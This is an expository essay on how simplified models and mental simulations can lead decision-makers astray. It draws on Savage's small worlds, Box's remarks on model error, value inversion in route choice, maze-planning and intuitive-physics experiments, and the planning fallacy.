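# How simplified simulations mislead the agents that choose actions by them

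## How an agent chooses an action by simulating it

People, organisations and computer programs often decide what to do by simulating their options first. A driver pictures the traffic on two roads before choosing one, an engineer computes the strain in a bridge before anyone builds it, and a chess program plays out possible moves before making one. Because these simulations are simpler than the world, the option that does best in a simulation can do badly in practice. How that happens is partly a question about decisions and partly a question about what one can learn from a description one knows to be incomplete.

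An *agent* is whatever does the choosing, whether a person, an organisation or a program. A *model* is a simplified description of how the world changes, including how it responds to what the agent does. A *simulation* is a run of the model, forward from some starting point, to see where an action would lead. People often use the last two words interchangeably. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, separate them with the example of a smallpox study. The model in that study was a static picture of Portland, Oregon: about 181,000 locations, and for each inhabitant a list of the times at which that person entered and left every place they visited in a day. The simulation started when the researchers added some infected inhabitants and followed the disease through the population. Running the model forward committed them to assumptions about what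 stays stable over time, which the static picture did not contain. (That people keep to their usual timetable during an outbreak would presumably be one.)

### The procedure

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954) gives a simple example. A cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

1. The agent represents the situation. The cook's model has a single unknown in it: the sixth egg is either good or rotten.
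2. The agent lists candidate actions. The cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.
3. The agent runs each action forward in the model. Breaking the egg into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and to no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. The saucer leads to a six-egg or a five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash in either case. Throwing the egg away leads to a five-egg omelet and perhaps the loss of a good egg.
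4. The agent scores the results. Savage's table has no numbers in it, but suppose that the cook gives one point for each egg in the omelet, takes off half a point for washing the saucer, and weights each result by its probability. The bowl then scores highest if the chance of a rotten egg is below one in ten. The saucer scores highest between one in ten and one in two, and above that the cook should throw the egg away.
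5. The agent acts on the best score.

An action's *simulated value* is its score in the model, and its *real value* is how well it does in the world. The procedure relies on actions with higher simulated value tending to have higher real value.

Savage grants that a rotten egg in the bowl raises new questions, such as what to have for breakfast instead. He deals with them by adding actions to the list, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". A plan of this kind is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent might end up in. Savage treats the choice of a policy as a single decision that the agent makes at the start. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the agent simulates. A cook who stops at the omelet has a shorter horizon than one who goes on to the toast, and the two may well choose differently, since a bad egg matters less to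 a cook who has bread in the house.

### What simulation saves

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works in much this way. He suggested that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", which it can use to try out alternatives, choose the best of them and react to situations before they arise. The procedure depends on the model including those possible actions. A captain choosing between two harbours, for example, needs a model in which the ship can go to either, which a tide table alone doesn't provide.

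Craik divided the process into three steps. The thinker translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back, as when someone builds a bridge from a design. He found the same steps in machines. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers and looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies so that its output closely followed the water level at a given place. On Craik's account, a model has to work the same way as its target, but only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment".

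Craik gave practical reasons for using models. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small model in a tank because it was cheaper and more convenient than a ship. A bridge designer who works on paper doesn't have to build each candidate bridge and send a train over it. Models can also run faster than the processes they imitate, as they must to predict a tide. And some trials are too dangerous to make. Craik mentions animals that represent a danger before it comes and so don't have to learn about it from repeated bitter experience. Similarly, the Portland researchers could not have released smallpox to see how it spread. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a later work in philosophy of mind, takes from Craik the view that prediction is the core function of mental models. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people simulate mazes and moving objects.

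Simulation has these advantages because the agent doesn't have to act in the real world, but for the same reason it can leave errors in the agent's model undetected. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* gives the example of a golfer whose sense of his own swing is off, so he expects his shots to land farther to the left than they do. Each time he imagines a swing, he predicts the shot with the same biased model, so imagining more swings won't expose the bias. He can find it by comparing imagined swings with real ones, particularly if they differ in the same direction every time. Aronowitz and Lombrozo do think that repeated simulation can improve a model in other ways, and they give examples from machine learning.

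### Why the model has to be smaller than the world

A model complete enough to avoid this difficulty may be too cumbersome to use. Borges illustrates this in *Of Exactitude in Science*, a one-paragraph story from 1946 about an empire whose cartographers made a map of a single province as large as a city, and a map of the empire as large as a province. These didn't satisfy them, so they made a map as large as the empire itself, matching it point for point. Later generations found it cumbersome and left it out in the sun and rain.

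A simulation that matched the world in every detail would be in the same position, because the agent might as well act and see what happens. Adding detail becomes unmanageable long before that point. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, the British statistician George Box (1979) writes that "this road is endless". His example is an ordinary statistical model, an equation for some measured quantity plus a random error. The modeller starts by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Someone objects that large errors may be more common than the bell curve allows, so the modeller adds a parameter for that. Then the errors might be lopsided, which takes another parameter, or each error might depend on the one before it, or on several earlier ones. The main equation could also have the wrong shape, and the modeller may have picked the wrong inputs.

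Savage ran into the same problem in decision theory. His theory shows that an agent with consistent preferences among acts chooses as if to maximise expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Taken to its logical extreme, the theory requires the agent to make one decision in its lifetime, by comparing every policy for the rest of its life against every way the world might turn out and picking one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do anything like it; even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on that principle is beyond human powers. He sums up the theory's principle with the proverb "look before you leap", and the way people actually live with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". People manage by confining their attention to a problem limited enough that they can look before they leap within it,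 which Savage calls a *small world*.

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads this as a restriction on the theory itself, which later Bayesians have ignored by applying Savage's axioms everywhere. His reading is somewhat stronger than what Savage wrote, since what Savage calls "ridiculous" is planning one's whole life in advance. But Savage does concede that his book's claim to realism depends on small decisions working like miniature versions of the single grand one.

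A small world leaves out distinctions. Suppose any egg in a dozen may be rotten, only one is brown, and the cook cares about the brown one. "The brown egg is rotten" then describes the cook's small world completely. In the world of the whole dozen, the same sentence covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, cases, one for each possible state of the other eleven eggs. Lumping these cases together does no harm as long as the other eggs make no difference to the choice. Craik had warned about the harmful case, saying that a symbol is liable to mislead when it represents two distinct types of thing.

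An act that is best in Savage's small world may not be best in the larger one. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the suit. The preference would presumably reverse if the person learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage answers that the analysis stopped too early. It treated owning a bathing suit as the final result, when the results that matter are ones such as swimming with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Once the model includes the location, preferences among those results no longer depend on where the picnic is.

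This works for the picnic, but it can mislead Jones, a man Savage introduces later in the book. Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it and go without a car. The simplest small world gives each choice one certain result. But the convertible makes up for its fragility only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and he would not buy a car at all if he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money. To use invented numbers, suppose the convertible is worth 10 to Jones with the holiday and 4 without it, while the sedan is worth 6 either way. When Jones imagines himself in the convertible, he probably imagines the holiday too, so he values the convertible at 10 and prefers it to the sedan. But if the holiday has only a one in four chance of happening, the convertible is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 =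 5.5, and he should buy the sedan.

The holiday is not a sure result either, since it might rain. Savage accepts that what look like consequences in everyday decisions are further gambles, and that a true consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". An agent could therefore keep adding distinctions, like those he added to the picnic, indefinitely. At some point it has to stop and trust that the missing ones would not change the ranking. Savage had no rule for where to stop, but he thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience, on which people in practice agree fairly well.

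Binmore raises a related problem about an agent who believes one event is more likely than another, then reverses that belief after receiving some news. Savage's theory assumes she had already worked through the implications of all possible news, in which case the reversal would be irrational. In a large world she cannot have done this, and Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to reconsider when something happens whose implications she never properly explored.

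Jones's model left out the holiday, which affects how much he will enjoy the car. A missing cause or a wrong equation is a *structural error*, an error in the form of the model rather than in its numbers. If Jones had included the holiday but overestimated its chances, a better estimate would have corrected his mistake. Because his model omits the holiday entirely, a better estimate of its chances can't help. Binmore gives Euclid's geometry as an example of a model used outside its range. The Greeks could have measured small triangles near home, found that the angles add up to very nearly 180 degrees, and had good reason to trust the theory. But the angles of a large triangle on the earth's curved surface can add up to much more, and measuring the sides more exactly would not correct the theory's prediction.

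### Which errors matter

In a 1976 paper, *Science and Statistics*, Box wrote that all models are wrong, and in 1979 he used the longer form, "all models are wrong but some are useful", as a heading. The 1976 paper is about how scientists learn by going back and forth between theory and practice, and it draws advice for modellers from the claim. Since adding detail can't make a model correct, they should look for a simple one. Since the model will be wrong somewhere, they should watch for the important errors, which Box compared to worrying about tigers rather than mice.

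Box's 1979 paper uses the example of the gas law *PV* = *RT*, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. The law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it is often close enough to be useful, and its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought there was no need to ask whether such a model is true. He thought the modeller should adopt it provisionally, work out the results as if believing it, and then criticise it by searching the differences between its predictions and the data for patterns it should have captured.

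Some statisticians disliked the slogan. D. R. Cox, in a 1995 comment, found it unhelpful because simplification is what a model is for. A street map, for example, isn't wrong because it leaves out the trees. Mark van der Laan called the slogan "complete nonsense" and objected to colleagues who had given up on basing their estimates on a true statistical model. *In Response to ‘Statistics as a Science, Not an Art’* (2015), a reader's letter in Amstat News, answered that for some problems all the models really are wrong and simple ones are still useful.

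Cox seems right that the slogan, taken alone, says very little. It applies equally to the gas law and to a horoscope. What a modeller needs to know is which errors matter for the purpose at hand, and here Box's paper has something more definite to offer. Suppose that a conclusion depends on some quantity β through a function *f*, and that the modeller uses β where the true value is β₀. The error in the conclusion is then approximately

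(β − β₀) × *f*′(β₀),

the size of the mistake multiplied by the rate at which the conclusion changes with β. A large mistake does little damage if the second factor is small, and a small mistake can do a lot if it is large. Box's example is a pair of standard statistical procedures that both assume bell-shaped errors. Analysis of variance, which compares averages, is fairly insensitive to departures from that shape. Bartlett's test, which compares how spread out several sets of data are, is so sensitive that a departure too slight for the usual checks to pick up can seriously invalidate the result.

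When an agent uses a simulation to choose an action, an error harms the agent only if it changes which action ranks highest. In the omelet problem, the bowl was the better dish if the chance of a rotten egg was below 10 per cent. A cook who estimates the chance at 1 per cent when it is really 9 is wrong by a factor of nine but still correctly chooses the bowl. A cook who estimates it at 9 per cent when it is really 15 makes a smaller error but wrongly chooses the bowl.

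The same can happen with whole models. Suppose a driver has three routes to work and two models of the traffic. All times are in minutes.

| | Real time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Route 2 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Route 3 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Average error | | 15 | 10 |

Model A underestimates the time for every route by 15 minutes. Route 2 still comes out fastest, so a driver who relies on Model A takes the best route but arrives later than expected. Model B has a smaller average error and is exactly right about two of the three routes, but it makes route 1 look like the fastest when it is the slowest. A driver who relies on Model B therefore spends 70 minutes on a journey that could have taken 50.

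Under Model B, routes 1 and 2 are a case of *value inversion*, in which the action or policy with the higher simulated value has the lower real value. A pair inverts when the difference between the two errors favors the worse option by more than the real gap between them. Route 2 is really 20 minutes faster, but Model B underestimates route 1's time by 30 minutes and predicts route 2's correctly, so route 1 looks 10 minutes faster. Under Model A the errors are equal, so the order stays correct however small the real gap is. Average error is therefore a poor guide for choosing between routes, because it measures how far each prediction is from the truth, while the choice depends on how the errors differ between routes.

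Some value inversions are harmless. A model that ranked routes 1 and 3 in the wrong order but still ranked route 2 first would lead the driver to the best route. This matters because, according to a theorem about policies, value inversions are nearly unavoidable.

Some errors also give the agent no sign that its model is wrong. The driver with Model B expects 40 minutes and takes 70, so may go back and check the model. A third model might be right about routes 1 and 3 but put route 2 at 80 minutes, giving it the same average error as Model B, 10 minutes. The driver who uses it takes route 3, arrives after exactly the 60 minutes the model predicted, and loses ten minutes every morning without any reason to suspect it.

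## How people simulate mazes and moving objects

Savage thought that people rely on judgment and experience to decide which details to leave out of a decision. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) worked out which details a planner with good judgment would leave out, and compared this with what people had in mind while planning routes through small mazes.

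Earlier research had mostly assumed that a planner starts with a complete picture of the task and saves effort by simulating fewer courses of action. On this view, a chess player has the whole board in mind but looks only a few moves ahead, or follows up only the moves that seem promising. Ho and colleagues studied how planners save effort by simplifying the picture itself. For example, a chess player can ignore a part of the board that has no bearing on the next few moves.

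### Which causes to keep

Ho and colleagues describe a task as a collection of causes, each with its own effect. In a living room, for example, pulling on the coffee table moves it, and walking into the couch causes a collision. A *construal* is the subset of these causes that the planner keeps. The goal and the available actions stay the same, and only the planner's model of what those actions do becomes simpler.

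The planner then works out the best plan within the construal, but has to carry it out in the real task. In one example, the planner's construal includes the coffee table but leaves out the couch. Pulling the table across the room goes smoothly in the construal, but in the actual living room the planner backs into the couch and stumbles over it.

To score a construal, Ho and colleagues therefore use the real value of the plan it produces, and subtract a cost for the effort of thinking about each cause:

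value of representation = real value of the plan − number of causes kept.

In symbols this is VOR(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − |*c*|, where *c* is the construal, π*c* is the best plan within it, *U*(π*c*) is how well that plan does in the real task, and |*c*| is the number of causes in *c*.

In an invented example, a maze has seven obstacles, but only two affect the best route, which takes 12 steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and so does each obstacle the planner keeps in mind. Running into a forgotten obstacle adds 6 steps.

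| Obstacles kept | Steps taken in the real maze | Cost of keeping them | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12 | 7 | −19 |
| The two that matter | 12 | 2 | −14 |
| One of those two | 18 | 1 | −19 |
| None | 24 | 0 | −24 |

In this example, including every obstacle scores no better than leaving out one that matters. The best construal includes two obstacles and leads to the same route as including them all. In general, the best construal need not lead to that route. If running into an obstacle added only half a step, leaving it out would score higher than including it, and the planner would do well to accept a slightly worse route in exchange for an easier problem.

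Leaving out obstacles also makes a planner optimistic. Taking walls out of a maze can never make the shortest route longer, so the planner who keeps one obstacle expects a journey of 12 steps at most and then takes 18. (People's forecasts for their own projects tend to be too optimistic as well.)

The formula is circular as a method for choosing a construal, because the planner can't tell how much worse its plan would be if it ignored the couch without working out what happens when the couch is there. Ho and colleagues did the calculation by brute force. Seven obstacles give 2⁷, or 128, possible construals, and their program found the best plan for each one and then ran it in the real maze. This is far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles, and they say explicitly that they don't think people do anything like it. The calculation provides a standard for judging people's choices,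 but doesn't explain how people might come close to it.

The program then gave each construal a probability that rose steeply with its score, so that a construal scoring one point higher than another was about 22,000 times as likely. It predicted how likely a person was to have a given obstacle in mind by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contained it.

### What people kept in mind

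In the first experiment, 161 people recruited online steered a blue dot through twelve mazes, each on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Every maze had the same black walls in the shape of a cross, plus seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. Players could see the whole maze before moving. After each maze, they saw it again with each obstacle highlighted in turn, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of that obstacle they had been at any point. Ho and colleagues call these questions awareness probes.

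Of the 84 obstacles across the twelve mazes, people mostly reported noticing the ones that the program expected a planner to keep. But people might simply notice whatever is close to their path, and the results of this experiment fit that explanation fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model of awareness with eleven possible influences and removed them one at a time. Removing the obstacle's distance from the person's path worsened the fit by 1,080 points on a standard scale, and removing the construal predictions worsened it by 499.

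They therefore designed four *critical mazes*, with obstacles that lay far from the best path but mattered a great deal for choosing it, for example because they blocked a shorter route. They also replaced the awareness ratings, which relied on people's reports of their own attention, with a memory test. The obstacles vanished as soon as the player took a first step, so people had to plan the route in advance. Afterwards, 78 people saw one green and one yellow obstacle on an otherwise empty grid and had to say which had been in the maze. In these recall probes, removing the construal predictions worsened the fit for accuracy by 112 points, while removing the next most important influence, distance from the path, worsened it by 6.

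People might also remember an obstacle because they looked at it for a long time or steered around it. Ho and colleagues tested the first possibility by having 88 other people look at the same patterns for as long as the original players had, while waiting for a red dot instead of planning a route. They tested the second by having 80 people follow a trail of breadcrumbs along a route that an original player had taken. The construal predictions still improved the fit to the original players' memories after allowing for what these two groups remembered, so looking and steering alone did not account for those memories.

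In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles were invisible until the player pointed the mouse at them, so the experiments recorded what people looked at while they were still planning. The construal predictions again accounted for which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them.

A planner that keeps the complete picture and tries out many routes could also produce some of these results, because it would notice the obstacles it ran into. Ho and colleagues ran two search programs of this kind 200 times on each maze. The programs mostly ran into obstacles near the start or down dead ends that looked promising, whether or not those obstacles affected the final route. The programs' predictions fitted people's answers less well overall.

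*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people build up a construal while they simulate instead of choosing it beforehand, which could explain how they reach a good one without comparing all 128. In the mouse experiments, the correlation between predictions and how often people uncovered each obstacle was higher for this account than for the older one, at 0.88 against 0.65 in the first experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the second. If people do work this way, they may miss the best construal, because they never compare the alternatives.

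Overall, the maze experiments support Savage's hunch that people are fairly good at leaving out what doesn't matter. But the mazes made this easy, because every obstacle was on the screen or one mouse movement away, and people knew that only obstacles could block them. Jones had no such list of causes to check when he imagined his convertible together with a holiday he might not get. The experiments also measured what people paid attention to, not how good their routes were.

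### Ignoring the ice

People also bring habits of attention from one task to the next. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will probably look out for ice, and someone who learned in southern California may not. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds these habits to the formula. A habit of ignoring ice makes construals that leave out ice more likely than their value would justify.

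One experiment used simulated drivers on a small grid. A driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and has to stop. A car on ice slips to the left or right with a probability of 0.4. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses the first of two icy patches and avoids the second. A driver with a strong habit crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars. Neither driver expects to slip on the ice it crosses.

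Suppose there are parked cars on both sides of the ice, and going around it carries an extra penalty of 2 points. Leaving aside the ordinary penalty for moving, a driver who ignores the ice values the direct route at 100 points and the detour at 98. But the direct route is worth only 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points, while the detour is worth 98, as the driver expected. This value inversion loses the driver 78 points on average, although the driver is wrong only about the ice.

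Banerjee and colleagues also tried to work out the simulated drivers' habits from their driving. Habits with minor consequences, such as ignoring traffic cones, were easier to detect than dangerous ones, such as ignoring parked cars, because the danger usually outweighed the habit and the drivers paid attention anyway. The simulated drivers have some protection against dangerous omissions by design, because they choose what to attend to partly by the real value of the resulting plan. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether real drivers have the same protection.

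### A physics engine in the head

The obstacles in a maze stay still, but to catch a ball or walk safely through a building site, a person has to predict how things will move. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013) that people do this with something like a video game's physics engine, the part of the program that calculates how objects fall and collide.

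On this account, a person judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by forming a rough picture of where the blocks are and simulating what happens next. Because eyesight is not exact, the person runs the simulation several times from slightly different starting positions, using approximate physics. If the tower falls in seven runs out of ten, the person thinks it has about a 70 per cent chance of falling.

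The account therefore implies that a person who counts imagined runs can't conclude that two events together are likelier than one of them alone, however bad the imagined physics is. Suppose someone imagines a ball flying towards a second ball, and in four runs out of ten the first ball hits the second and the second lands on grass. Those four runs also count towards the total for the second ball landing on grass, so that total is at least four out of ten.

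People sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a woman concerned with social justice, and 85 per cent rated it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery and three colleagues looked for the same error in judgments about moving objects.

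In the first experiment, 60 people watched clips of a pink sphere dropping towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards it from the side. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. People then estimated either the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass or the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Eight scenes appeared twice, once with each question, with other scenes in between. Nobody mentioned noticing the repetition until the researchers pointed it out. On average, people gave a higher chance to the two events together than to the sphere ending up on the grass.

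People might misread the longer question by taking "and" to mean "or", or by answering how likely the grass is *if* the cannonball hits. So in a second experiment, 180 people each answered one of three versions, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen". The wording made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 100 people, used new scenes, and the error appeared in all of them: two balls flying towards a bucket, a single ball that might bounce off a barrier into a tube, and a still picture of a tower in which one block could be heavy or light.

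| Scene | People | Average estimate for one event | Average estimate for both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 37.40% | 44.69% | 7.29 |
| The same, with three wordings | 180 | 39.35% | 46.53% | 7.18 |
| Two balls and a bucket | 100 | 33.07% | 43.15% | 10.08 |
| Ball, barrier and tube | 100 | 31.03% | 34.73% | 3.70 |
| Tower with a block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.00% | 44.77% | 4.77 |

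The differences are modest, but such an error can change a decision. Suppose a person can bet on the sphere landing on the grass, or on the cannonball hitting the sphere and the sphere landing on the grass, for the same prize. Someone who trusted the average estimates would take the second bet. They could have known without any physics that it is the worse bet, because it never wins when the first one loses and sometimes loses when the first one wins.

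### Whether the errors count against simulation

Ernest Davis, one of Ludwin-Peery's co-authors, had already criticized the physics-engine account in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), where he and Gary Marcus argued against relying on simulation to explain how people reason about the physical world. Critics of the account say that simulating everyday scenes would take an unrealistic amount of computation, and that the account doesn't explain the mistakes people make. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021) identified three commitments that they think any simulation theory must make, argued that these conflict with what psychologists know about thinking in general, and reported three more experiments that gave evidence against them.

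*Broken Physics* is more cautious, suggesting that people might simulate but combine the results in a biased way. Or they might simulate in some situations and use rules of thumb in others, in which case the theory needs to explain when they switch. In follow-up work, Ludwin-Peery found that people who make large errors on the Linda problem tend to make large errors about dice too, but not about moving objects. So the error about moving objects probably has a different cause.

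Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They accept the experimental results, but point out that counting runs prevents the error only if the person simulates the same scene for both questions. The short question asks about the sphere without mentioning the cannonball, so some people may sometimes imagine the sphere falling on its own. The long question mentions the cannonball, so they have to imagine both.

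To put this into numbers, let *h* be the chance that the cannonball hits the sphere, *a* the chance that the sphere then ends up on the grass, and *b* the chance that it ends up there if nothing hits it. Let *s* be the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The two estimates are then

chance of grass = *s* × [*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*] + (1 − *s*) × *b*,

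chance of a hit and grass = *ha*.

In an example with invented values, a sphere is directly above the hole and the cannonball has a chance *h* = 0.8 of hitting it. The sphere's chance of landing on grass is *a* = 0.9 after a hit and *b* = 0.05 otherwise. The chance of a hit followed by grass is therefore 0.72. A person who simulates both objects puts the chance of grass at 0.73, which is consistent because it is not below 0.72. A person who leaves out the cannonball puts it at 0.05, because the sphere drops straight into the hole. If people include the cannonball 87 per cent of the time, their average estimate is 0.87 × 0.73 + 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.64. This is below 0.72, so the group commits the fallacy even though most of its answers come from a full simulation.

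Subtracting one estimate from the other shows when to expect the error, which is whenever

(1 − *s*)*ha* > (1 − *sh*)*b*.

If people always simulate the cannonball, *s* is 1, the left side is zero and the error can't occur. If the sphere starts above the hole, *b* is close to zero, and even a small tendency to forget the cannonball is enough to cause the error. If the sphere starts above the grass, *b* is large and the error should disappear. With *b* = 0.95 and the other values unchanged, the average estimate for grass is about 0.92, well above 0.72.

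In the scenes that Ludwin-Peery used, the sphere was always wholly or partly above the hole. Bass and colleagues showed 60 new people fifteen scenes, with the sphere in five starting positions and the cannonball heading for a direct hit, an indirect hit or a near miss. Across all fifteen scenes, people correctly gave the two events together a lower chance than the single event, by 5.9 percentage points. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they wrongly gave the two events together a higher chance, by 9.0 points.

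Each person also estimated *h*, *a* and *b* in separate questions, so Bass and colleagues had only *s* left to fit. The best value was 0.87, and with it the formula's predictions for the size of the error in the fifteen scenes correlated at 0.91 with the actual sizes. However, in two of the starting positions people made the error although the formula predicted little or none.

If this explanation is right, people make much the same mistake as the driver with Model B in the previous section. The wording of the question changes which model a person runs, so the omission affects only one of the estimates. An agent comparing two plans could go wrong in the same way if only one comes with a description of what might interfere with it.

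Bass and colleagues make a good case that people sometimes leave out the cannonball, but a weaker one that people simulate what remains. The formula takes people's own estimates of *h*, *a* and *b* as given, and doesn't explain how they arrived at them. It would fit the answers just as well if people used rules of thumb and overlooked any object the question didn't mention. Bass and colleagues also tested only the cannonball scenes. A person could plausibly leave out the second ball on its way to the bucket, but it is less clear what they would leave out of a tower of blocks, where every block helps to hold up the rest.

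### How much people can imagine at once

People may leave out the cannonball because they can probably move only one imagined object at a time. Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman reach this conclusion in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), based on nine experiments with 313 people in total.

In the basic task, people watched an animated ball bounce and then disappear. They had to imagine the rest of its motion and indicate when it would have hit the ground. Their estimates were close to the truth for one ball but changed markedly for two balls moving independently. Balaban and Ullman compared the estimates with two computer models, one that moved both balls at the same time and one that moved only one ball at a time. The one-at-a-time model fitted better. Suppose the balls should land after two and three seconds. A person who imagines both at once can give both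 times correctly, but a person who finishes with the first ball before starting on the second might not have the second one land until five seconds have passed.

In Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), Ullman says that past findings had led the researchers to expect a limit of three or four objects, similar to the number people can follow by eye. He adds that people don't feel any such restriction when they picture a tower of blocks falling. The researchers also tested other explanations. People did much better when the two balls stayed visible, so the difficulty lay in the imagining. They did somewhat better when the balls moved in tandem. Offering them more money for correct answers made no apparent difference, which suggests that they weren't just saving effort.

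This fits well with partial simulation, since a person who can move only one object at a time in their mind has good reason not to add a second unless the question calls for it. But it is harder to reconcile with Bass and colleagues' assumption that people simulate both objects properly whenever the question mentions both. To predict a collision, a person needs to know where two moving things are at the same moment. Someone who moves them in turn could perhaps do this by advancing each a little at a time, but the result would probably be worse than the formula assumes.

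People also seem to simplify the objects themselves. Video games commonly draw an object in detail but use a much rougher shape to compute its collisions. In experiments that Yichen Li and colleagues published in 2023, people appeared to do something similar. They watched one irregular shape move towards another, which disappeared before the collision, and pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, reanalysed the answers of 178 people. On average, people responded 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading into a hollow than when it was heading for a bulge, although the true collision times were the same. One would expect this if people had mentally filled in part of the hollow. In a second task, people were worse at noticing a small piece added inside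 a hollow than one added to a bulge.

People fill in the hollows only slightly. Gizdov and colleagues calculated that filling them in completely would have made the difference more than 400 milliseconds larger. They could reproduce the average effect with simple geometric smoothing of the outline, and also with image-recognition programs stopped partway through training, before they had learned to trace the hollows accurately. They think this supports the idea that rough shapes come from limited resources. But the effect in people grew from about 21 milliseconds to 53 as the time to the collision got longer, and the image programs can't account for that increase because they work from a single still picture.

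### What would separate the two views

Defenders of simulation can now explain people's errors by several shortcuts. People may run only a few simulations, leave out objects, move the remaining ones one at a time and round off their shapes. Gizdov and colleagues reasonably point out that a mental simulation couldn't be perfectly accurate, so errors alone don't refute it. Critics could reasonably reply that a theory with enough shortcuts can accommodate any error. The shortcuts therefore have to predict errors that nobody has yet observed. The formula from Bass and colleagues partly did this when it predicted that the conjunction error would vanish for a sphere above the grass. A harder test would be to see whether the value of 0.87 from the cannonball scenes also predicts the size of the error for the bucket and the tube.

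Rewording the question would test whether the error comes from partial simulation or biased counting. Suppose people had to say how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass "whether or not the cannonball hits it". If the error arises because people leave the cannonball out of their simulations, it should shrink or disappear, since both questions would now mention the cannonball. If people simulate the whole scene but count the runs badly, the new wording should make little difference.

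Neither result would show that people simulate, because a person who uses rules of thumb can also forget the cannonball. To show that, researchers need evidence about what happens between the question and the answer. A central question in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, is whether the brain keeps updating the state of the objects over short intervals of time. A simulation has to pass through the positions between the start and the end, as a video game does. The main alternative the study describes is a learned link between sight and action, which is quick and good enough for familiar situations but fairly inflexible. The two should lead to different behavior when the situation changes. If an experimenter weakens gravity or puts a new barrier in the ball's way, a person who simulates can take the change into account at once,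 while a person who relies on a learned link should need practice first.

The answer may differ from task to task. Gizdov and colleagues cite recent evidence that people blend simulation with more abstract reasoning, depending on the problem. If so, researchers would have to run such tests separately for towers, mazes and flying balls.

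## Why imagined project plans run late

People who plan a project also run a simulation in their heads, though it covers weeks or years instead of a second or two. They picture the steps in order and estimate when the last one will end. That date is usually too early, even when the planner knows that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction*. They considered scientists and writers notoriously prone to it, and cited a study of engineers who underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take.

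The best-known late projects are large buildings. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to open it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. But promoters of such projects may deliberately give low estimates to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, therefore studied everyday tasks such as essays and household chores, and found the same optimism.

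### One path among many

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested how the error might arise. People judge how likely an outcome is by running a mental model of the situation and noticing how easily the model produces that outcome. This rule of thumb, the *simulation heuristic*, makes whatever is easy to imagine seem probable.

Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people tend to imagine events taking their normal course. In one study, students read about a man who died when a truck hit his car on the way home, and completed the sentence "If only ..." as his family might. When the man had taken an unusual route, 33 students changed the route in their answers. When he had taken his usual route but left work early, only 8 did. Nobody wrote that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, which would also have saved him. The study was about past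 events, and they hypothesized that the same tendency affects planning. If they are right, planners seldom imagine the surprises that make projects late.

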